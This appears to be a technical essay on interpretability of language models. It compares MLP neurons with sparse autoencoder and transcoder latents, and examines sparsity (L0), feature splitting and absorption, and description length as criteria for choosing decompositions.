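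This symmetry is weaker in real models. It covers rotations but not every invertible matrix, since stretching the stream would change its length. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) cautions that LayerNorm and bias terms restrict it further. A separate learned gain for each coordinate after the normalisation restricts it too. Training can also favour axes that the architecture doesn't. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that a privileged basis emerges in the residual stream, and attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the size of its updates separately for each weight. The enormous activations that Delisle and Tan studied fit this account, since they occur in a few individual coordinates.

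Still, the residual coordinates are weak candidates for meaningful parts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that separately trained copies of a transformer compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. The largest model tested had only 70 million parameters, but if the hypothesis holds more widely, a coordinate in one copy needn't correspond to any single coordinate in another.

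Like the residual stream, the output of an MLP is not in the neuron basis, because $W_{\text{out}}$ has already mixed the neurons together. So an experiment that uses MLP outputs as "the neurons" and finds them uninterpretable provides little evidence about whether the neurons before the mixing are interpretable.

### What happened when researchers rotated the neurons

The debate over whether neurons are special predates language models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the held-out images that most activated a given neuron in an image classifier and looked for what those images had in common. They then did the same for random directions in activation space. The images for random directions looked just as coherent, both in networks trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. The researchers concluded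 that the information is in the space as a whole and that individual neurons have no special role.

The comparison was by eye and covered only the images with the highest values along each direction. A viewer can usually find something that ten similar images share. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of inspection doesn't explain what a direction does on other inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same claim with a score. They assembled a set of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly down to the pixel. For each neuron, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and measured how well those regions matched each labelled concept:

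$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the neuron is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where at least one of these holds}}.$$

A neuron counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but changing it didn't affect how the networks ranked. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of concepts detected fell by 80%. Interpretability fell as they gradually increased the rotation. As with any invertible basis change, the network could still classify every image exactly as before. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also reports a large drop for an AlexNet trained on objects.

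This is a measured example of the third premise, that equally faithful bases can differ greatly in quality. But here the neurons were the better basis, by a factor of five. The comparison is limited because a random rotation is a weak competitor and a neuron that tracks an unlabelled concept scores zero. Even so, the neurons' perfect faithfulness score did not show that they were a good basis.

Later work, such as *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), found many single neurons that match concepts the network was never explicitly taught. But by 2022 opinion was moving against neurons again, mainly because of polysemanticity, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed treating features as directions, though it also listed interpretable neurons among the findings that motivated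 the theory. Superposition is a stronger objection than the one from 2013. If a network has more features than neurons, no invertible change of basis can give each feature its own part, because the new basis has only as many parts as there are neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are polysemantic, a circuit built from them should be large, since the network would spread each relevant feature over many neurons. Researchers have assumed this more often than they have tested it. Arora and colleagues noticed, for example, that reports on an influential 2025 method for tracing circuits through learned features had never included results from running the same tracing on plain neurons. So they ran a comparison of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

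They used a benchmark on subject-verb agreement with four kinds of sentence. The simplest uses pairs like "The parents" and "The parent". The others put a distracting noun nearby, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". For each kind, they found a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 held-out pairs.

Each circuit used one type of part. The types were MLP activations before $W_{\text{out}}$, MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and latents from the Llama Scope SAEs, which cover the three preceding locations with dictionaries eight times as wide as the vectors. They estimated how much each part contributed to the model's preference for the right verb form, kept the parts with the highest scores, and measured faithfulness and completeness for circuits of different sizes.

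Arora and colleagues first estimated each part's contribution with *integrated gradients*. This method moves a part's activation in small steps from its value on the other sentence of the pair to its actual value, averages the gradient of the verb preference along the way, and multiplies by the total change. At similar scores, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Both are loosely called "neurons", and a single matrix maps the activations to the outputs. Arora and colleagues suspect that the privileged basis explains the gap. Consistent with this, their further analysis found more extreme outliers among the contributions of MLP activations, so a few activations accounted for more of the effect.

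SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP activations. That gap closed when *RelP* replaced integrated gradients, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. RelP holds the model's nonlinear steps, including the attention pattern and the SiLU multiplier, fixed at the values they took on the given input, so that almost everything left is linear. In a linear function, each input's value times its gradient is exactly its share of the output. The exception is the product in a gated MLP. If a neuron computes $2x \cdot 3x = 6x^2$, its gradient is $12x$, and multiplying by $x$ gives $12x^2$, twice the true value. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. These changes affect only which parts are chosen for the circuit, and the final tests ran on the unmodified model.

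With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, a tiny fraction of the almost 460,000 that Llama 3.1 8B has at every token position. The advantage over MLP outputs also held when the researchers selected parts from single sentences without the paired alternative. In the appendix, they repeat the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with Google's SAEs. The hundredfold advantage over MLP outputs appeared again on the 2B model, and the advantage was also substantial on the 9B model. The claim about SAEs is more modest for the Gemma models, where the neurons approached the SAEs' performance without clearly matching it. Quadrupling the size of the SAE dictionary for Gemma-2-2B made little difference.

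### What a small circuit shows about its neurons

Circuit size measures how few neurons matter for one behaviour when the rest are fixed at their averages, not how few are active. Using averages hides neurons that are always on. In a later case study, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared at many token positions in every dataset. Ideally, an SAE would have no latents like these, but L0 would count any it had.

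Circuit size also doesn't measure how many meanings each neuron has. In a separate experiment on adding two-digit numbers, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose contribution depends on the last digit of the answer. One neuron contributed almost only when the answer ended in 7. Its score for a random sum ending in 7 is higher than its score for a random sum with a different ending 99% of the time. Yet its automatically generated description concerns the format of years in texts about American presidents, so it apparently has another role outside addition. A neuron with ten meanings can still belong to a small circuit if the task involves only one of them. Narrow, templated tasks like subject-verb agreement therefore favour neurons the most, and the neurons in a small circuit for such a task may still be highly polysemantic.

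However, the comparison may have slightly favored the SAEs, because an SAE's reconstruction error could enter the circuit as one more part if its score was high enough. The error is a whole vector that nobody can label, so a circuit that includes it may look smaller than it really is. The SAEs came from a single published suite per model family, though, and better ones might do better.

Small, readable circuits may also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by leogao, studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero. It reports circuits that are readable at the level of individual neurons and often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, though the models are extremely expensive to train and run. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* responds with four lines of evidence that the pruning method used to find those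 circuits misrepresents the models, and it warns against just seeking the smallest circuit that performs the task. This warning applies somewhat to the Llama results, which also rank circuits by size and score. I expect the problem to be milder there, because Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated contributions and tested what happens when the circuit is removed.

The circuits are also still hard to read. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they looked for circuits made of connections, they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

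### The Texas example and automatic descriptions

One example shows most clearly how much of a neuron circuit people can read. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier asked one of their own models for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and had used learned features to trace its steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question. They kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens. From these they picked by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups matching the categories from the Anthropic work: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

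They tested the groups by multiplying their activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every one of the six groups except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the strength of just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

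The interventions are good evidence that the groups do roughly what their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence that neurons are readable in general, because the researchers kept only 23 of the 257 neurons and chose them partly because their descriptions made sense. Someone who already knew what explanation to expect could probably find 23 neurons that fit it.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the human choices. Their system records which input tokens drove each neuron and which output tokens it promoted, groups neurons with similar records, and uses language models to write and score descriptions of the groups. The input record matters because the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers. A label based on the words right next to where a neuron fires can therefore miss much of what it responds to.

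The team compared the automatic descriptions of hand-made groups from the Texas circuit with an expert's. A language model predicted the group's behaviour from each description, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the true values.

| What the description covers | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that drive the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Outputs the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

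The language model had 20 attempts per group and kept the best, and another language model did the judging, so its lead on outputs may be partly an artefact of this setup. The full system also recovered sensible groups without hand-picked neurons. The model under study normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Setting one group, labelled "Dallas Texas", to zero cut that to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Silencing most of the other groups had little effect. The team still had to choose the number of groups (64).

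In these results, people interpret a group of neurons, or a selected few, in the context of a task. The identity decomposition presents the whole network at once, so it would be uninformative even if every neuron had a single clear meaning.

### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons directly with *transcoders*, sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. It treats each neuron as two parts, one for positive and one for negative activations, and keeps only the most active parts, around 50 at a time.

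On Gemma 3 4B, this simple pruning left a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. But when the researchers trained one linear map to correct the pruned output, the model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output much more accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems not to matter to the model's behaviour, and which decomposition is more faithful depends on the measure. The linear map also changes the direction that each neuron writes to, so the corrected version is no longer quite the original neurons.

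Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how easily one can tell apart the texts that activate different parts. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on the texts that activate them most, but noticeably worse on texts from their whole activation range. So a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. Inspecting only the top examples, as Szegedy and colleagues did, therefore makes neurons look easier to interpret than they are.

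Transcoders were much better at fine distinctions. In a test of 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the best neuron for each phrase separated texts with and without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But the text that activated that neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, while for transcoder latents it did 75.6% of the time. The neurons are therefore a poor decomposition for rare and specific concepts, even though they score well on a standard test.

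Surprisingly, some transcoder latents closely copy individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for latents that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37.1% for the largest, and they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all latent activations. In early layers they were often rare. Nothing in a transcoder's training rewards it for copying neurons, so this is reasonably good evidence that many late-layer neurons are natural parts of the computation. The copies aren't exact. In one layer they checked, a typical copy fired about a third as often as its neuron, perhaps because it leaves out some of the neuron's weaker uses.

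Learned decompositions can also fail to recover the neurons when the neurons are the right decomposition. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP output is, by construction, the sum of a few neurons' vectors. The average cosine similarity to those vectors was 52.6% higher for transcoder latents than for SAE latents. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the SAE average was at most about 0.66. The model is artificial, and its neurons are the right decomposition only in the sense that the architecture adds up their vectors, which may not each have a clear meaning.

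### Neurons as the baseline

Neurons therefore work best as units in late layers, at high activations and on narrow tasks, and worst for rare concepts and across their full range of activity. The case for residual-stream coordinates is much weaker. The identity decomposition gets the same perfect faithfulness score in all these cases, so the score is not evidence about whether neurons are good units.

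Arora and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new sparse dictionary compare it with MLP neurons. The neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error, so a learned dictionary must improve on them enough to justify its training and its errors. The comparison should use the activations before $W_{\text{out}}$ mixes them. Almost any sparse dictionary will look like a large improvement over MLP outputs, but on the Llama agreement tasks the neurons gave most of that apparent improvement without any training.

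## Sparsity as the second requirement

Sparsity, which L0 measures directly, is the most common candidate for the second requirement. The original neurons of a residual stream are not sparse, because almost every entry of a typical activation vector is non-zero. But it isn't obvious why a decomposition with few active parts should have the right parts.

### Why the right parts might be sparse

The argument starts from the assumption behind SAEs that the network represents concepts as directions and that any one input involves only a few of them. At the word "Canada", for instance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) would expect the activation vector to be a sum of directions for concepts like "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The network may have directions for thousands of other concepts, but they contribute nothing here, so only a few strengths are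 non-zero when we write the vector in terms of the true directions. In almost any other basis, each true direction has a component along most of the axes, so most strengths are non-zero.

So if the assumption holds, the true features give a sparse code. Using sparsity as a criterion requires the converse, that a sparse code consists of the true features, which doesn't follow. The assumption is also less plausible for some concepts than for others. A "noun" feature would be active on a large share of all words, and any penalty on active latents discourages giving it a latent of its own.

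The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1961 Horace Barlow hypothesized that sensory neurons encode a signal using as few spikes as possible. Olshausen and Field applied a related idea to natural images in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They looked for a set of patterns whose weighted sums could reproduce small patches of the images. Much like the loss of an SAE, their objective had one term for preserving the information in the image and another for the sparseness of the weights. The patterns they found resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, each of which responds to structure at one orientation, in one small region and within a limited range of scales.

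Principal components analysis is a plain change of basis. It picks perpendicular axes in order of how much variance they capture, and if we keep all the axes, it rebuilds every image exactly. In a second 1996 paper, Olshausen and Field noted that the principal components of 8×8 image patches don't give a full set of patterns resembling simple cells. They got those patterns by requiring sparseness as well as preserving information. In 1997 they examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, whose directions overlap. Most SAEs have dictionaries of this kind.

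This is the best evidence that sparse parts can be the right parts, because biologists had already recorded from the cells and knew what the parts should look like. Nobody has a comparable record of a language model's true features, so for language models the success of sparse coding is only encouraging.

### Three features and two neurons

A small example shows what sparsity adds to faithfulness. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network uses three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

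$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

Exactly one feature is active on each input, with strength 1, and all features are active equally often. The table gives the number of non-zero strengths that three decompositions need for each feature.

| Decomposition | A active | B active | C active | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5/3 |
| Basis with axes along A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
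| Dictionary of A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three decompositions reconstruct every activation vector exactly, so no faithfulness score can distinguish them. The neurons' L0 would be 2 if A did not happen to lie along an axis.

The basis along A and B needs two non-zero strengths for C, because $C = -A - B$, so the average over the three vectors is 4/3. No other basis has a lower average. A vector has a single non-zero strength only if it lies along one of the basis directions. A basis for the plane has two directions, and A, B and C lie along three different lines, so at least one of them needs two strengths.

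The three-entry dictionary is not a basis, so this limit doesn't apply to it. An ordinary ReLU encoder can also find the right strengths. When A is active, the dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. L0 therefore rules out the identity and every other invertible basis change here, and favours the dictionary that contains the true features.

This works only because one feature is active at a time. If A and B were both active, the activation vector would be $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the same encoder would return 0.5 for each, so the rebuilt vector would be half as long as it should be. It would also be impossible to tell from the vector alone whether A and B were both active or C was active with strength −1.

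### How useless decompositions can be sparse

Training often penalises L1, the sum of the absolute strengths, instead of L0. Without the rule that every decoder direction has length one, we could bring L1 as close to zero as we like by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. The same rescaling works on the copied neurons, so an L1 penalty without this rule wouldn't rule out the identity.

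Even with unit-length directions, L1 makes active latents too weak. If a single feature is active with strength 1 and the latent has the right direction, the loss at latent activation $z$ is $(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

L1 can also rank decompositions differently from L0. In the three-feature example, the average L1 is 1.24 for the original neurons and 1.33 for the basis along A and B, so L1 favours the neurons even though the other basis is sparser. (Both measures put the three-entry dictionary first.) Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, accordingly describes L1 as controlling sparsity only indirectly. Some newer SAEs use a penalty that behaves more like a count:

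$$\sum_j \tanh\left(c\,|z_j|\,\|d_j\|_2\right).$$

Each term levels off near 1 when a latent is strongly active, so the penalty hardly pushes strong latents down. The penalty also includes the length of the latent's direction, so lengthening the direction while shrinking the strength does not lower the penalty.

Counting the active latents exactly would remove these problems but leave a worse one. If the decoder can be any function, one latent can encode the whole activation vector. For example, interleaving the digits of the two entries of $(3.14, 2.71)$ gives 32.1741. The decoder reads every other digit to recover 3.14 and the remaining digits to recover 2.71, so the reconstruction is exact with an L0 of 1. The method works for any number of entries at any fixed precision, with an extra digit per entry if the vector is signed.

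This latent is uninterpretable. Adding 0.01 to it raises the second neuron by 0.1, while adding 0.9 lowers the first neuron by 0.1 and raises the second by 1. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) excludes codes like this by requiring *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of several active latents together is approximately the sum of their individual explanations. Without it, a reader would have to consider combinations of latents, which quickly become too numerous to keep in mind. A linear decoder always has this property, because each latent adds its own vector regardless of which others are active.

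A linear decoder still allows the *lookup-table decomposition*. Its dictionary contains every activation vector in the dataset, scaled to length one, and its TopK encoder with $K = 1$ keeps only the largest dot product. A vector has a larger dot product with its own direction than with any other, and that dot product is the vector's length. The SAE therefore reconstructs the whole dataset perfectly with one active latent per input. The usual constraint that dictionary directions have length one doesn't rule this out, because these directions already satisfy it.

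The lookup table is as uninformative as the identity decomposition. The identity has few parts, but nearly all of them are active on every input, while the lookup table has a separate latent for every data point. Explaining one of its latents therefore means explaining the data point it came from, which was the original problem.

Testing on new data catches a small lookup table, which has no entry for an unfamiliar vector, but it doesn't catch a large one. In a plane, any vector is within half a degree of one of 360 directions spaced one degree apart, so a single latent leaves at most 0.008% of the vector's squared length unexplained, even if the vector is new. The number of entries needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a table for GPT-2 with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, which would need $50{,}257^{128}$ entries,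 a number with 602 digits.

Nobody will build that table, but training can still move an SAE towards it. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same test error, the widest and sparsest had begun to memorise examples, and their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset.

### Splitting a feature into special cases

SAEs trained on language models have far too few latents to form a lookup table, but they show milder versions of the same tendency. One is *feature splitting*, in which a feature that has one latent in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one.

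Consider two features, X and Y, each of which is either present or absent. Suppose that X is present on 30% of inputs, Y on 30%, and both together on 10%. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.6. Now add a third latent whose direction is the sum of the other two, and use it alone whenever both features are present. X fires by itself on 20% of inputs, Y on 20% and the combination on 10%, so L0 falls to 0.5 while the reconstruction stays the same. As Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, L0 always falls in this way, by exactly the share of inputs on which both features occur. (Whether the extra latent also saves bits depends on how strongly the two features are correlated.)

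The same step works for three or more features. With 20 features, a dictionary with one entry for each combination would again be a lookup table, with 1,048,575 entries and never a need for more than one active latent.

Splitting isn't always a defect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B that has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Depending on the purpose, this may be more useful than a single latent for both. The dozens of latents that an earlier SAE had for the letter "P" in different contexts are harder to defend, and Ayonrinde and colleagues give them as an example of wasted capacity.

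Chanin and colleagues counted splits by training a classifier to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, using only the most useful latent, then the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. If one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split. The sparser SAEs had more splits per letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test, so the test has become something of a standard, though it covers only spelling.

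Splitting is also limited in how much purer it can make each latent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a group of ReLU latents can pick out a concept exactly only if no other data lie inside the region that the concept's examples span. Each latent supplies one flat boundary, and flat boundaries can't cut a hole in the middle of a region. So if other fruits lie among the apples in activation space, no number of extra latents will separate them from the apples.

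### Absorption

*Feature absorption* is more harmful than splitting, because the latent seems to have a clear meaning but doesn't fire in some cases where it should. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on tokens starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. A researcher looking at typical examples would label it "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on the token "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

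This happens because SAEs are trained to use few active latents. The word "short" always starts with "S", so an SAE with a separate latent for each feature would need two active latents to represent it. If the "short" latent's direction also contains some of the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent can stay off, and the reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent.

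Chanin and colleagues checked that this was happening. The cosine similarity between the "short" latent and the direction a linear classifier uses to detect "S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the latent fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the general latent does on other words, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Setting the latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but had no significant effect when they first removed the "S" component from the latent.

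They also reproduced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features, where the right answer is known. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one of the rare features occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the rare feature's latent took on the sum of both directions. This lowers L0 from 0.40 to 0.35 without losing accuracy, so the sparsity objective rewards the wrong answer, and better optimisation wouldn't help.

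*A is for Absorption* tested real SAEs by looking for tokens whose first letter a linear classifier recognised but the SAE's latents for that letter missed. It counted a case as absorption if one other latent clearly carried the missing information. It found absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rates rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. The true rates are probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main letter latent fires weakly.

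*C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty to reduce absorption and checks whether the penalty also works for rare letters. The results are reassuring. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption rates for Q, J and X were below 0.1, no worse than for common letters like C and S. Across all 26 letters, absorption was slightly more common for frequent ones (rank correlation 0.40), although 26 data points are weak evidence of a trend.

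A stronger sparsity penalty can also merge specific features into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a parent concept like "fruit" with children like "apple", "banana" and "pear". (They call the merging "absorption" too, though it is a different effect.) With $k$ children active at once, an SAE can either use $k$ latents and be exact, or use one shared latent and leave an error of $\alpha^2$ for each child, where $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes a child from the shared direction. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the shared latent is cheaper when

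$$\lambda + \alpha^2 k < \lambda k, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For three children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. In tests on synthetic data, the switch happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. The optimal parts thus depend on the size of the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

A decomposition with absorption can still be faithful, because a longer label that lists the exceptions would pass every test. But a researcher who wants to use a latent to monitor for bias or deception needs to know about the exceptions, and optimizing for sparsity encourages them.

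### How many latents should be active

If the true features exist, some particular number of them is active on average, and an SAE with a lower L0 can't represent them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents may be worse than too many. Previously, the usual view was that too many is harmful and any sufficiently small number is fine.

For example, suppose an SAE can use only one latent at a time to reconstruct two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. If the latents match the true directions, the SAE is exact when the first feature is alone but misses one feature when both are present, giving a squared error of 1 on those inputs and 0.4 on average. If the first latent is instead tilted towards the second feature, in a direction proportional to $(0.6,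 0.4)$, the error is 0.308 when the first feature is alone and 0.077 when both are present, for an average of 0.154. The mixed latent has less than half the error of the correct one at the same sparsity.

They prove a more general version for perpendicular features and TopK SAEs. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows active latents, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so gradient descent moves away from it when training starts there.

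In a larger simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. The true dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by error at equal sparsity would keep the wrong one. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed several features according to the correlations between them. When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one contains a negative amount of the other. For example, a "French poetry" latent might include a negative component of "Harry Potter".

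With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features but still got many latents right. These errors were also easier to correct. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully learned them.

In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from how similar the decoder directions are, since latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In simulations, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the latents also did best at roughly that L0 on a benchmark of over 100 concept-detection tasks. Most of the published SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined had an L0 below 100.

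This is good evidence that very sparse SAEs are a problem, but weaker evidence for an L0 of 200 in particular. The similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range in one of the Gemma layers, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad values. The right L0 also seems to depend on the test. In the earlier work on first letters, also on Gemma-2-2B, the cleanest single latents appeared at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the early layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though this varied a lot between letters. A single L0 may not suit every latent either. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma latents seemed to fire too often, while others seemed purer than at 200.

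The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues showed that the correct L0 doesn't guarantee the correct features. Reconstructions with equal scores can also preserve different information. Deshpande constructed two with the same squared error and an L0 of 1, each of which preserves a coordinate that the other distorts. He then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra term that protects information a linear classifier could use. This reduced the loss of such information by about 11% at essentially the same error and sparsity. But on a different model, the extra term didn't make concepts easier to detect from a few latents, so the information it preserved wasn't necessarily in a more readable form.

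The best L0 also changes with the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best value was about 7.6 instead of 11. So L0 alone can't serve as the second requirement. It excludes the identity, but it favours the lookup table unless the researcher also requires a linear decoder and limits the size of the dictionary. L0 can't be used to set that limit, because it counts only active latents and ignores how many entries the dictionary has.

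## Description length as the second requirement

Identifying an active latent takes about 7 bits in a dictionary of 100 latents and about 20 bits in a dictionary of a million. *Description length* counts these bits together with the bits for the latents' strengths, so it penalises both a long list of active latents and a very large dictionary. The *minimum description length principle* is to prefer, among equally accurate explanations, the one that takes the fewest bits to send.

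The minimum description length principle comes from statistics, where people use it to choose between models. Ramirez and Sapiro applied it to learned dictionaries in 2012. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that the entropy of a learned code fell until the dictionary reached the correct number of features and then rose, though they found this only on synthetic data. Ayonrinde and colleagues, who cite both, turned the principle into a criterion for choosing between SAEs in 2024. Work on splitting a network's weights in 2025 and 2026 started from the same idea.

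### Sending activations to a friend

Suppose a researcher has a large set of activation vectors and wants to send them to a friend, who must be able to rebuild each one to within a stated tolerance. The researcher sends the latents' strengths for every vector and, once, the decoder that turns strengths back into vectors:

$$\text{description length} = \text{bits for the strengths} + \text{bits for the decoder}.$$

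The bits for the strengths grow with the number of vectors and the bits for the decoder don't, so with enough data the strengths take up most of the message. The tolerance can apply to the reconstruction error or to the rise in the network's loss when the reconstruction is spliced in. Without a tolerance, the constant decomposition would always give the shortest message.

Let $B$ be the number of bits for one strength and $D$ the number of dictionary entries. Each active latent costs $B$ bits for its strength and $\log_2 D$ bits for its name, which gives the bound of Ayonrinde and colleagues:

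$$\text{bits per vector} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

This is an upper bound because a friend who knew how often each latent fires could agree on shorter names for the common ones.

The formula penalizes larger dictionaries. An SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs about 1,405 bits per vector. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the name of each active latent, so the larger SAE can use only about 62 active latents for the same description length.

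These numbers describe a real SAE, an openly available one for layer 8 of GPT-2, a small language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared it with the neurons and with the lookup table of every possible 128-token text. Naming one of that table's $50{,}257^{128}$ entries takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits. By their formula, the three cost:

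| Decomposition | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Original neurons | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

For the lookup table, however, the paper gives 13,993 bits. That is 7 × 1,999, so the authors seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The sum is 2,006 bits. At 13,993 bits, the lookup table's description is ten times as long as the SAE's and far longer than the neurons'. At 2,006 bits, it is much shorter than the neurons' and only about 40% longer than the SAE's.

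The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder. The SAE's decoder has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. The SAE saves almost 4,000 bits per token over the neurons, so it makes up for its decoder after roughly 34,000 tokens, which is very little text. The lookup table takes more bits than the neurons unless many activation vectors repeat. Even a table that covers only the data at hand has to contain each distinct vector in full, at 5,376 bits, and the sender still has to send a name and strength for each token. The size of the decoder is therefore a much better reason to reject the lookup table than the length of the names.

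The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the neurons and the lookup table are exact apart from rounding, and Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair for this reason. The neurons would also need fewer bits if the friend accepted a 7% error. On the other hand, the comparison slightly undercounts the neurons' bits, since 7 bits are enough only for strengths that are never negative. Residual-stream activations can be negative, so each needs an eighth bit, which brings the neurons' total to 6,144 bits. The SAE's lead over the neurons looks real, though smaller than in the table, and its lead over the lookup table depends mostly on the decoder.

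### Handwritten digits

The main experiment uses MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues kept only the SAEs that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then reduced the precision of the strengths until the error began to rise noticeably, which left about 5 bits for each non-zero strength. Finally, they used the rounded strengths to calculate how many bits an efficient code would need for each SAE.

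The result depends on L0 in three ways:

- With many active latents and a narrow dictionary, most of the bits go on strengths, and the total rises in a straight line with L0. The latents look like small fragments of digits or, at the dense end, like principal components.
- With few active latents and a very wide dictionary, naming the latents takes most of the bits. These are the SAEs that had begun to memorise whole digits.
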